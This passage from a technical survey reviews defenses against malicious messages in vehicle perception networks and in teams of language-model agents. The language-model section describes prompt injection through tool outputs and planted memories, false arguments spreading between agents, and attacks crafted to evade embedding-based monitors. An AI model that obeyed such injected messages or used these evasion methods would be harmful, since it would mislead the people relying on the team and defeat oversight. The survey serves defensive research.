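The groups are then no longer random, but the estimate corrects itself. If it is too low, an attacker stays among the trusted vehicles, their group fails, and the estimate rises. If all the attackers are in the suspicious group, the trusted group passes and the estimate falls slightly. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true number of attackers.

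In tests on V2X-Sim with five simulated vehicles and attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible, PRBI identified every attacker, usually within two to four frames. It wrongly flagged 6 percent of honest vehicles when there were two attackers and none otherwise. With two attackers, its average precision was 65.8 to 71.9, depending on how the vehicles combined their maps, compared with 56.4 for one vehicle alone.

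PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 6.7 for PASAC and 7.1 for ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC's figure is for finding the largest clean group, and it needs far fewer draws to find smaller ones. PRBI converges more slowly in large teams, taking about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At five frames per second, 500 frames last 100 seconds, and by then many of the cars would have driven apart.

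PRBI needs a correct first frame. If that frame is already false, honest vehicles will disagree with it. The method also assumes that any group with an attacker fails the comparison, but one false car among ten real ones leaves agreement at 0.91, higher than in normal driving.

### Building up trust from past reports

MATE, by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), updates its trust in each vehicle as reports come in. When a vehicle reports an object that others also see, its trust rises. When it fails to report an object that should be visible to it, its trust falls. This is Bayesian updating, often with a beta distribution, whose mean is

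trust = α / (α + β),

where α counts the evidence for a vehicle and β the evidence against it.

Liu and colleagues point out that a vehicle can stay highly trusted while repeatedly reporting a false object, if most of its other reports are true. If a vehicle reports 19 real cars and one false car in every frame, its trust settles near 19/20, or 0.95. Watching it for longer doesn't help, because the ratio of true to false reports stays the same.

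The SABER defense therefore keeps a separate trust score for each suspicious pair of vehicle and object. If a pair starts at α = β = 1, ten contradictions about one car would lower that pair's score to 1/12, or about 0.08. A vehicle's overall trust cannot exceed its lowest pair score, and SABER flags the vehicle when its overall trust is below 0.1.

Honest vehicles also make mistakes, so SABER first looks for persistent contradictions. For each pair, it keeps a running total that rises with each contradiction and falls with each agreement, but never below zero. For example, if honest vehicles are contradicted in 10 percent of frames and the test is set to detect a rate of 50 percent, each contradiction adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and each agreement subtracts 0.59. When the total reaches a threshold, SABER starts scoring the pair against the other vehicles' reports. It leaves out the suspect's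 own reports because they would support the false object.

The tests used OPV2V scenes with three to five vehicles. One attacker added or removed a single object for ten frames. Each cell gives the percentage of attackers caught, then the percentage of honest vehicles wrongly flagged.

| Attack on feature maps | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method, object removed | 30, 28 | 95, 26 | 86, 1.3 |
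| Zhang and colleagues' method, object added | 27, 27 | 34, 21 | 88, 1.4 |
| PGD, object removed | 31, 27 | 77, 26 | 49, 1.3 |
| PGD, object added | 25, 28 | 27, 21 | 56, 1.4 |
| SOMBRA, object removed | 91, 3.3 | 97, 27 | 86, 1.6 |

SABER has by far the best balance against four of the five attacks. MATE catches more of the attackers that remove objects, but it also flags about a quarter of honest vehicles. LUCIA does best against SOMBRA, which changes the whole feature map, but is little better than guessing against the other attacks. The PGD rates include failed attacks, which leave less to detect. Liu and colleagues do not report average precision. When vehicles share feature maps, SABER has to run detection on each sender's map separately.

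SABER depends on honest vehicles that can see the disputed object. If only one can, its report conflicts with the attacker's, and there is no other honest report to compare them with. SABER may also react too late to an attack that lasts only one or two frames, and an attacker that keeps switching targets spreads the evidence over many pairs. The tests assume a single attacker and a trustworthy ego vehicle.

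### Small errors that lead to unsafe driving

The position-shifting attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* exploits the thresholds of these defenses by repeating small shifts over several frames. The table shows the percentage of attacks each defense detects in simulated data when it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean cases. Random guessing at that false alarm rate would detect 5 percent of attacks.

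| Defense | Shifts of 0.5 to 2 meters | Shifts of at most 0.5 meters |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73 | 5–13 |
| LUCIA | 7–10 | 5–9 |
| MADE | 8–9 | 7–8 |
| PoseGuard | 96–99 | 58–84 |

ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5 percent of the larger shifts. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square meters, so it misses the 2-square-meter conflict created by moving a 4-meter car sideways by half a meter. The attack alters about 50 of the 140,000 places on the feature map, which barely changes the averages that some defenses compute over the whole map.

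These small errors can still affect driving. In a simulator, the attack made the victim brake for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads and reduced its speed by an average of 52 percent within a second. In 4 of 10 other runs, it hid an obstacle's true position and delayed braking, which cut the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

PoseGuard, the paper's own defense, compares features only around objects that matter for the victim's next moves, so it depends on selecting the right objects. It detected the attack in all 22 driving runs. But it mainly recognizes more forceful versions of the attack, and it caught only 9 to 15 percent of a gentler version, which also succeeded less often. The paper does not test an attacker optimized against PoseGuard.

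### Turning a defense against an honest vehicle

Defenses based on agreement treat a vehicle that disagrees with the others as probably dishonest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, show that an attacker can exploit this without compromising a vehicle or sending a false message. The attacker places a physical object that some honest vehicles detect and another does not, and the defense then flags the vehicle that missed it as untrustworthy.

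The next table shows how often each defense penalized the honest victim on OPV2V, in the setting where the attack worked best. The last column adds TrustReflect, a countermeasure from the same paper.

| Defense | No attack | Attack | Attack, with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MADE | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA | 37% | 57% | 10% |

CAD reported a conflict at the object in about half of all frames. ROBOSAC hardly reacted, for the same reason that it misses single false cars. Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to small errors helps a defense catch subtle lies but also makes it vulnerable to this attack. Despite these rates, the attack lowered average precision by at most 6 points. Excluding the victim from every frame would lower it by 5 to 11 points.

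With TrustReflect, each vehicle runs the defense on its own data and marks any area that looks suspicious as uncertain. The other vehicles then ignore that area when they judge the vehicle. A vehicle that sends false data can also mark an area to avoid a penalty, but its data from that area then has no effect. It could still use this to withhold a true observation, such as a pedestrian that only it can see.

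### Simulated traffic and small teams

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that most evaluation still relies on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. The tests of PRBI, GLST and SABER also used only simulated data.

The few results from real roads are mostly worse than those from simulation. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with vehicles and roadside sensors, CAD detected 22 percent of the larger position shifts, compared with 50 percent in simulation with the same perception network. CAD's occupancy maps were so noisy that they often conflicted without an attack. MATE penalized the honest victim in 28 percent of cases without an attack, about twice its rate in simulation. PoseGuard did better, with a detection rate of 81 percent.

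Small teams also make false alarms look less serious. If a defense wrongly flags each honest teammate 1.3 percent of the time, independently, a vehicle with four honest teammates loses at least one in about 5 percent of decisions. With 20 honest teammates, that rises to 23 percent of decisions, or 64 percent at MADE's intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

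## Defending teams of language-model agents against malicious messages

Teams of language-model agents face the same problem with messages in ordinary text. Several agents answer a question, read each other's answers over a few rounds and then vote, so one false but well-argued message can change the result. The defenses use familiar ideas, such as finding the compromised sender, repairing its message or outvoting it. In tests they greatly reduce the success of known attacks, but most of those tests used models that are now old, and few defenses have a proof.

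### What changes when messages are text

In a typical team, agent i writes its message in round t from three inputs:

rᵢ(t) = LLM(question, agent i's own history, its neighbors' messages from round t−1)

A FoodCollector agent can only interpret the eight numbers it receives as a location and some distances. Messages to a language model have no such fixed format. They can contain claims, but also instructions to use a tool or repeat the message to other agents, and the model may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker can plant the text in an agent's prompt, its stored memory or the output of a tool.

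Honest agents also pass on what they read. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, describes attacks in which honest specialist agents pass along an attacker's text until it reaches one that can use a privileged tool, though each agent may look safe when tested alone.

Developers usually build these teams from models that others have already trained, so they can't train senders and receivers together, as in adversarial training. They have to put the defense outside the models, where it can inspect, rewrite, block or count messages.

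### How a false claim spreads

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* includes a multiple-choice question about why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The right answer is "concert", but the attacker tries to get the team to choose "building". The attacker correctly says that a stadium needs power for lights and sound and that a concert could not take place without it, but then concludes that the building's need for power is the real reason.

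Suppose that five agents discuss this question, and that agents 4 and 5 are attackers. Both can write only to agent 1. Agent 1 also exchanges messages with agent 2, and agent 2 with agent 3. The discussion could go like this, with invented answers:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 4 and 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no messages yet) | Concert | Concert | Concert | Building | Concert, 3 to 2 |
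| 1 | Building | Concert | Concert | Building | Building, 3 to 2 |
| 2 | Building | Building | Concert | Building | Building, 4 to 1 |
| 3 | Building | Building | Building | Building | Building, 5 to 0 |

Agent 1 reads two arguments for "building" and one for "concert", and changes its answer. It then repeats the argument to agent 2, which repeats it to agent 3, although the attackers never write to either. Cutting off the attackers after round 1 would be too late, because agent 1 is now spreading the argument itself.

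In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread in a team of 65 agents, where the share giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 10 to 51 percent in three rounds. According to *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that a single deceptive agent could cancel everything a team gained from working together.

### Cutting the links of suspect agents

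G-Safeguard looks for attackers in the pattern of messages. After each round, it does the following:

1. It converts each agent's text and each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it hears from and the messages between them.
3. The network outputs the probability that each agent is an attacker.
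4. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so they can't send messages in the next round.

The network learned from labeled conversations between agents running GPT-4o-mini, and it also worked on teams running other models. After training on teams of eight, it held the share of bad answers in the 65-agent team to 12 percent. It makes no language-model calls, so it adds no tokens (the word fragments used to measure and bill model use).

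The next table gives the percentage of agents that gave bad answers to commonsense questions in teams with randomly chosen links. Ordinary mistakes count as bad answers, so the percentages are well above zero before the agents exchange messages.

| Model | Before any messages | After three rounds | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 44.1 | 21.6 |
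| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.6 | 41.1 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 | 76.3 | 32.2 |

G-Safeguard prevents most of the damage. But the first column in effect shows how the agents do without communication, and the defended agents do slightly or clearly worse than that with every model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, however, two of the five models improved on their first answers.

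G-Safeguard also backfired in one setting. When attackers planted instructions in tool outputs, teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved more often with the defense than without it in all four network shapes tested. With random links, the misbehavior rate rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent.

### Separating infected agents from attackers

G-Safeguard treats agent 1 in the example as either an attacker or harmless, but agent 1 is neither. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a category for infected agents, which start with a good answer and later adopt a bad one. In one of the paper's experiments, attack success was 11 percent higher for planted memories and 30 percent higher for tool attacks when the defense dealt only with the original attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

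INFA-Guard's detector is also a graph neural network. For each agent, it uses the embedding of the latest message, the change in the embedding since the previous round and the average embedding over all rounds. The change matters because a sudden switch of opinion is a sign of infection. The network outputs the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

An infected agent must have caught the false claim from a neighbor. Training therefore adds a penalty for each agent,

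P(infected) · (1 − a)² · (1 − b)²,

where a is the highest probability that any neighbor is an attacker, and b is the highest probability that any neighbor is infected. If an agent's own probability of infection is 0.8, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the penalty is 0.41. If a rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.005, because the infection now has a likely source. This reasoning ignores the possibility that an honest agent changes its answer for the worse without help from anyone.

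When INFA-Guard flags an agent as infected but the agent has no suspicious neighbor, it clears the agent if the agent is far from any known attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising. Otherwise, it also flags the agent's most suspicious neighbor. It then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' messages.

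Each cell below gives the percentage of agents behaving badly after three rounds, then the percentage of tasks that the majority of agents got right.

| Team and attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, false arguments | 59.3, 41.7 | 31.7, 68.3 | 23.3, 76.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 67.5, 33.3 | 13.1, 88.7 | 2.1, 98.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, planted memories | 38.3, 63.3 | 18.0, 83.3 | 6.1, 96.7 |
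| Qwen3-235B, false arguments | 79.3, 16.7 | 26.3, 78.3 | 13.4, 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, planted memories | 44.0, 53.3 | 13.3, 88.3 | 8.7, 91.7 |

INFA-Guard does better in every row, but it reads 7 percent more tokens and writes 9 percent more. Most of the majority scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 tasks per test. If so, the gap between 68.3 and 76.7 is only five tasks. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of agents or attackers in these tests. In separate tests without retraining, INFA-Guard reduced bad behavior from 20.9 to 9.1 percent in teams of 20, and from 17.3 to 9.2 percent in teams of 50.

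Some of the improvement may come from the rewriting model's ability to answer the questions rather than from detecting infection. That model, GPT-4o, is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects and is instructed to give the correct answer. Testing GPT-4o alone on the questions would show how much this contributes. Replacing attackers also requires a single operator who controls the whole team.

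### Correcting single sentences

STAR, the defense in the sentence-level paper, keeps the useful parts of a suspect message. It needs no training and works in four steps:

1. A language model checks every sentence in a message, gives its confidence in each verdict, and writes a correction for each sentence it considers false.
2. STAR adds up the confidence values for the false sentences.
3. If the total is above 0.3, STAR flags the agent and inserts the corrections into its message.
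4. The final vote leaves out the flagged agents.

In the stadium example, the checker accepts the first two sentences and rejects the conclusion with a confidence of 0.4, which is enough to flag the agent. Because the threshold is low, an honest agent can lose its vote over one sentence that the checker wrongly rejects. STAR caught more than 70 percent of malicious agents with every model and dataset, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

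In the main tests, two of the five agents were attackers that read each other's messages and coordinated their arguments. The table shows the percentage of questions the team answered correctly under attack.

| Model and defense | General knowledge | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, none | 72.0 | 53.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen-Plus, G-Safeguard | 84.8 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-Plus, STAR | 85.8 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
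| GPT-5-Nano, none | 39.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano, G-Safeguard | 70.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano, STAR | 80.0 | 59.5 | 41.0 |

With STAR, the GPT-5-Nano team chose the attacker's answer on 12 percent of general-knowledge questions, down from 59 percent. STAR did worse than G-Safeguard on logic questions with the same model, perhaps because each sentence in a faulty argument can be true by itself. Results were similar with seven agents and three attackers.

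Correction mattered more than excluding agents from the vote. The GPT-5-Nano team's score on general knowledge fell from 80.0 to 52.8 without correction and to 73.8 without exclusion. STAR roughly doubles the number of tokens per question, from 17,707 to 36,029. The paper does not report running time.

STAR can only correct errors that the checker recognizes. A checker that can recognize them may also be able to produce the answer alone, which would make the team unnecessary. The paper doesn't test the checker by itself. The team is less likely to be redundant on long tasks, where checking one step can be much easier than doing all the work.

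### Testing a message before delivery

The defenses so far act after an agent has written something harmful, which is too late if the agent has already sent private data to a stranger. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a message's effect before the receiver gets it.

SAIGuard embeds each agent's role, memory, tools and history. It attaches the new message to the receiver's embedding and passes all the embeddings through a two-layer graph neural network. Each layer approximates one round of discussion, so SAIGuard predicts the outcome without running a language model. A second network, trained only on attack-free conversations, reconstructs the predicted state of each agent and of the whole team. A large reconstruction error means the message would lead to an unusual state.

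The threshold for the error comes from attack-free conversations:

threshold = median + 3 · 1.4826 · MAD.

MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If the normal errors are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the MAD is 0.1 and the threshold is about 1.44. One odd conversation in the training data barely changes the threshold. SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages from outside the team. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard prompts the sender to write a new one.

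The main tests used eight agents, three attacks at once and GPT-4o-mini. Each table cell gives task accuracy, then attack success, averaged over four network shapes.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arguments in math problems | 84.6, 19.3 | 87.3, 9.4 | 88.0, 8.5 |
| Tool attack | 40.2, 54.1 | 66.9, 18.1 | 88.2, 9.6 |
| Planted memories | 52.7, 51.2 | 77.8, 39.7 | 94.3, 3.4 |
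| Messages altered in transit | 77.7, 14.0 | 86.1, 2.3 | 89.0, 0.0 |

SAIGuard does much better than G-Safeguard against attacks through tools and memories, but it also has an easier task. When it detects a malicious prompt entering an agent, it replaces the prompt with a harmless one, so the agent cooperates instead of attacking. This isn't possible if an outsider operates the compromised agent and the defense has access only to its messages.

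The simulation contributes less than one would expect from the method's name, raising the detector's F1 score on planted memories from 96.0 to 98.7 percent. Shi and colleagues motivate the simulation with a test on six agents, in which an attack changed no agent's state by more than 3 percent but changed the combined state by 52 percent. If the combined state is a sum or an average, this can happen only when the individual states largely cancel out, which makes even small changes look large relative to the total. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack grew as it spread.

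Their evaluation measures accuracy and attack success but not token use or running time. The detector is small compared with a language model, so most of the extra tokens and time probably come from writing new messages.

### When malicious messages resemble honest ones

G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard all depend on embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) shows that such defenses can fail when malicious messages have embeddings close to those of honest ones.

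Suppose a detector accepts any message that scores at least 0, and every honest message scores at least γ. If moving a message's embedding by a distance x changes its score by at most Lx, the detector also accepts every message whose embedding is within γ/L of an honest one. Training on crude attacks can enlarge this accepted region, because when the malicious examples are far from the honest ones, the detector can separate them with a wide margin γ without learning where the honest messages end.

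Zhang and colleagues propose using the model's uncertainty to decide how much to trust a message. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and the entropy −Σ p log p is high when many tokens are about equally likely. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 0.99. The defense averages the highest entropies in a message and gives the message a low confidence score if the average is high. It then either blocks messages with low scores or shows the score to the receivers and tells them to discount uncertain messages.

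The table gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions without an attack, then the average under three attacks designed to resemble honest messages.

| Model | No defense | G-Safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0, 38.8 | 68.0, 39.3 | 68.0, 52.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0, 68.1 | 78.0, 66.9 | 80.2, 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4, 64.5 | 75.2, 64.8 | 78.2, 71.9 |

G-Safeguard gave almost no protection here. Using confidence as a defense recovered about half of the loss or more, and it did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But confidence became less useful for identifying malicious agents as honest agents repeated false claims. Its score, which appears to be an AUC, fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, close to guessing. Blocking uncertain messages from the start kept the score at 0.75. Attacks also succeeded more often in dense networks, 48 percent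 of the time when every agent could write to every other and 16 percent when only a tenth of the links existed.

The three attacks targeted embeddings, and none tried to raise the confidence score, so an adaptive attacker could do better. The defense also needs direct access to the token probabilities, because an outsider running its own agent could report false ones. Showing receivers a score is weaker than applying a reliability weight, as ADMAC does, because a language model may not follow an instruction to discount a message.

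### Redundant review and voting

Two simpler defenses are Challenger, in which agents question each other's answers, and Inspector, in which an independent reviewer corrects messages. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Inspector reduced bad answers to commonsense questions from 59.3 to 26.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3 to 76.3 percent for Qwen3-235B. Challenger reduced them to 45.9 and 72.8 percent, respectively. Inspector's reviewer read more than twice as many tokens as the team itself.

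Voting needs no reviewer, but its timing matters. In the stadium example, a vote before the discussion would have produced the right answer. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, use this advantage in SecMAS. A manager splits a task into subtasks and gives each to a group of agents, which answer without reading each other's messages. SecMAS then selects one answer:

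1. It converts all m answers into embeddings and measures the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.
2. For each answer, it adds up the similarities to the m − f − 2 most similar others, where f is the assumed maximum number of malicious agents.
3. It selects the answer with the highest total.

With ten agents and f = 2, each answer needs support from six others. Two attackers can support each other's answers, but those answers must also resemble several honest ones.

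In the tests, each group had ten agents, and one group included two malicious ones. The attackers used a language model to improve their answers over 15 rounds against a copy of the system. When they knew the other agents' answers, the manager's model and the rule for combining answers, their success rate against existing rules reached 100 percent. On news tasks with a manager that summarized all the answers, they succeeded 61 percent of the time without any of this information. SecMAS reduced their success rate to nearly zero, even when they optimized their answers against it. Its main drawback is that ten agents have to answer every subtask.

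These tests made honest agents more likely to agree, because the test set contained only tasks on which Claude Opus 5 confirmed GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The value of f also matched the true number of attackers.

### What the SecMAS guarantee requires

SecMAS comes with a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose that each honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, except with a probability of at most δ. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − mδ, the selected answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

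C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

For m = 10 and f = 2, C² is about 10.2, so guaranteeing a similarity of 0.8 requires an ε of at most about 0.02. For the guarantee to hold 95 percent of the time, each honest answer must have a similarity above 0.98 with a probability of 99.5 percent. Two correct answers in different words will often be less similar than that. High similarity doesn't guarantee truth either, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" can have similar embeddings.

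The proof also covers only the answer to each subtask, so the manager could still combine good answers badly. The near-zero attack rates are more persuasive evidence for SecMAS than its guarantee.

Other formal results make different compromises. The limit on changes in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* applies to numbers and has no clear equivalent for free text. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent scores its neighbors' answers, drops the F lowest and revises its own answer using the rest. The paper gives conditions on the communication network under which honest agents can reliably improve their answers. These conditions can keep information flowing between groups, but the agents still have to identify the bad answers when scoring them.

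A team can also fail by never reaching agreement, even if it accepts no false answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* requires agents to agree on a value that an honest agent originally proposed, and finds that most failures are of this kind.

### Does the subset vote carry over?

A receiver could apply the ablated message ensemble to text, but with nine agents and subsets of two messages, each decision would take 28 language-model calls. Unless the answers come from a fixed list, the receiver would also need a judge to label them, as in SMSR.

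The certificate's proof would still hold, because it doesn't require errors to be independent. But the assumed limit C on false messages is much harder to justify when honest agents repeat false claims. If two of eight teammates are attackers and each persuades a different honest teammate to repeat its claim, four of the eight messages are false, and a receiver that allows for only two gets no warning that the limit has been exceeded.

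Agents can vote on their first answers, before any discussion, which keeps the count of independent senders correct but prevents them from improving each other's work. They can also record where each claim came from, so that five repetitions of one report count as one. This is difficult when agents summarize and combine what they read, because their summaries can omit the source.

Yang and colleagues point out that agents with the same model, prompt or sources can make the same errors, so their agreement may overstate the evidence. If five honest agents choose between two answers and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 percent of the time when all five always make the same errors.

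Correlated errors can sometimes help the vote. If two of the five agents are attackers that always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest agents are right. This happens 51 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 80 percent of the time if their errors are identical. The greater danger is that if an argument misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the others too. INFA-Guard may increase this risk when it replaces attackers with copies of one honest agent.

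Giving agents different models should make their errors less correlated. SecMAS's tests drew each agent's model at random from six. A designer can measure the remaining correlation by counting how often two agents are wrong on the same question. If each is wrong on 20 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 percent, so a rate well above that suggests correlated errors.

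### Old models and new ones

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-5-Nano. STAR's tests also included the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The main exception is SecMAS, whose agents ran GPT-5.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Llama 4.

Newer or larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Without a defense, Qwen3-235B did much worse than GPT-4o-mini against false arguments but much better against tool attacks, where 14 percent of its agents misbehaved, compared with 68 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. In STAR's tests, GPT-5-Nano answered 8 percent of commonsense questions correctly under attack, while GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 16 percent correctly. Attacks in the SecMAS tests had high success rates against existing rules, which shows that teams with more recent models still need a defense. Those results don't show whether G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard,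 STAR or SAIGuard would work as well for these teams as for the older ones.

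## What the defenses cost a cooperating team

A defense hinders a team on every step, even when nobody attacks. The same defense can barely reduce performance in one task and ruin it in another, depending mostly on how often only one sender knows something useful.

### Costs and reference points

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost clean performance | Return without the defense minus return with it, when no message is corrupted |
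| Honest messages rejected | Share of honest messages that the receiver drops, alters or outvotes |
| Computation and delay | Time from the arrival of the messages to the action, on average and at worst |
| Extra training | Steps of experience and hours of computing, including those spent on training attackers |

When Ma and colleagues added the message filter R-MACRL to an unattacked T2MAC team in StarCraft, the win rate fell from 81.2 to 80.9 percent because the filter altered correct messages. The share of messages rejected is hard to interpret by itself, because rejecting a report does no harm if three teammates repeat it but may lose the team the game if no one else reported the target.

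A defense can also reduce one kind of overhead while adding another. Song and colleagues object to the training and deployment overhead of earlier defenses, but their own symbolic messages can contain up to about 256 numbers each, compared with eight in a FoodCollector message. On a slow radio link, message length could matter more than training time.

A defense that throws every message away is perfectly robust, because its performance is the same with and without an attack. Judging a defense therefore takes the no-communication baseline (S) as well as the undefended team's clean performance (U) and attacked performance (U′). If D and D′ are the defended team's clean and attacked performance, then

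share of the benefit of communication kept = (D − S) / (U − S)

share of the damage prevented = (D′ − U′) / (U − U′).

By the figures Li and colleagues published, ROBOSAC keeps (78.0 − 63.5) / (81.3 − 63.5) = 81 percent of the benefit and prevents (77.3 − 39.7) / (81.3 − 39.7) = 90 percent of the damage. The 78.0 is the average precision with three honest teammates, the group size ROBOSAC used in that test. Li and colleagues did not run ROBOSAC itself on frames without an attacker, so its actual precision on those frames could be lower.

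### One witness against seven

Most of the lost performance comes from cases where only one sender has a piece of information. With eight messages and k = 2, only 7 of the 28 pairs include that sender's message, so the other 21 can outvote them. They probably will if all messages with nothing to report look the same, because the policy then gets an identical input 21 times. A second sender with the same information isn't enough either, because only 13 pairs include a message from at least one of the two, and the other 15 outvote them.

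A larger k cannot solve this. Any given message appears in a share k/(N−1) of the subsets, whether it is true or false. To outvote all the other subsets, a lone witness needs

k/(N−1) > 1/2.

To keep a lone liar from doing the same, the receiver needs

k/(N−1) < 1/2.

No value of k meets both conditions. Even if the other subsets split their votes and the witness wins, its seven votes are too few for a certificate, because a receiver that allows for one or more false messages requires at least eight.

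Refusing to act on a lone report can lower an agent's average score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 20 points by following a true report and loses 5 by following a false one. Following reports then raises its score on average whenever more than one in five is true. A vote doesn't take these gains and losses into account. Caution would be much easier to justify if a false report could cause a crash.

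Sun and colleagues suggest training several policies with different values of k and switching between them during play. Using a large k in quiet periods could let the receiver use information that only one teammate has, but it would also expose the receiver to the first false message of an attack. The designer would also have more policies to train.

### Why five agents are too few

The ablated message ensemble performed poorly in Yu and colleagues' tests even when no messages were corrupted. They attribute this to the loss of "exclusive information", which is common in tasks such as Treasure Hunt.

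The size of their teams makes the problem worse. Each of the five agents receives four messages, so the ensemble can allow for at most one false message. The table shows what each choice of k offers.

| k | Subsets | Clean subsets, one false message | Clean majority | Subsets containing a lone witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | No | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

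Subsets without corrupted messages are in the majority only when k = 1, but an agent that alone has seen something important is then outvoted 3 to 1. With k = 3, that agent wins 3 to 1, but so would an agent sending a corrupted message. Yu and colleagues do not state which k they used, so it is unclear whether their ensemble had a guarantee that lowered its performance or had no guarantee.

Their attacks also have no fixed limit C, because they corrupt each message with probability p. Even at p = 0.1, two or more of the four messages are false on 5 percent of steps, and a 50-step game has a 93 percent chance of at least one such step. A larger C would not help, since all four messages are sometimes false.

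When Ma and colleagues added the ensemble to two communication methods in four tasks with larger teams of seven to ten agents, clean success rates rose in all eight cases, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, measured a fall from 88 to 23 percent in Gold Panner, where only one agent sees the gold. How much voting over subsets lowers the success rate therefore depends mainly on the task and the team. A designer can estimate the drop in advance by counting how often a useful fact reaches the receiver from only one teammate.

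### How common attacks must be

A defense that lowers clean performance can still be worth having if attacks are frequent enough. Let c be the performance it costs without an attack, g the performance it gains under attack, and a the share of frames or games that are attacked. The defense pays for itself on average when ga > c(1 − a), or

a > c / (c + g).

ROBOSAC loses c = 81.3 − 78.0 = 3.3 points of average precision when there is no attack and gains g = 77.3 − 39.7 = 37.6 points under attack. The break-even share is c/(c + g) = 3.3/40.9, so the defense improves average precision overall when attackers strike in more than about 8 percent of frames. This is an approximation, because average precision pools detections from many frames, and the score for a mix of attacked and clean frames is not exactly the weighted average of the two scores.

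The next table applies the same formula to other results from earlier sections. Costs and gains are in points, except for the median, where they are percentages of the area each cooperative agent covers.

| Defense and task | Clean cost | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C, Hallway | 3 | 98 | 3% |
| ROBOSAC, vehicle detection | 3.3 | 37.6 | 8% |
| Median in a trained team, coverage | 3.5 | 2.6 | 57% |
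| DMAC with T2MAC, StarCraft | −2.5 | 32.6 | Pays without attacks |
| Ensemble, Gold Panner | 65 | −28 | Never pays |

The test in the last row was unfavorable to the ensemble, because the attack altered every message, which violated the assumption behind the vote. Readers also can't use the table to rank the defenses, since each row has a different task and attack.

The no-communication baseline, a vehicle that ignores its teammates, scores 63.5 whether or not anyone attacks. An undefended vehicle that uses their messages scores higher than that until attackers strike in about 43 percent of frames. ROBOSAC beats the baseline at every attack rate in this test.

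The 8 percent figure depends heavily on its inputs. If the agreement check wrongly rejected every group in 10 percent of clean frames, the vehicle would fall back on its own sensors in those frames, and the break-even share would rise to 11 percent. If the vehicle correctly recognized all five teammates as honest and used all their messages, it would lose almost no performance in clean frames.

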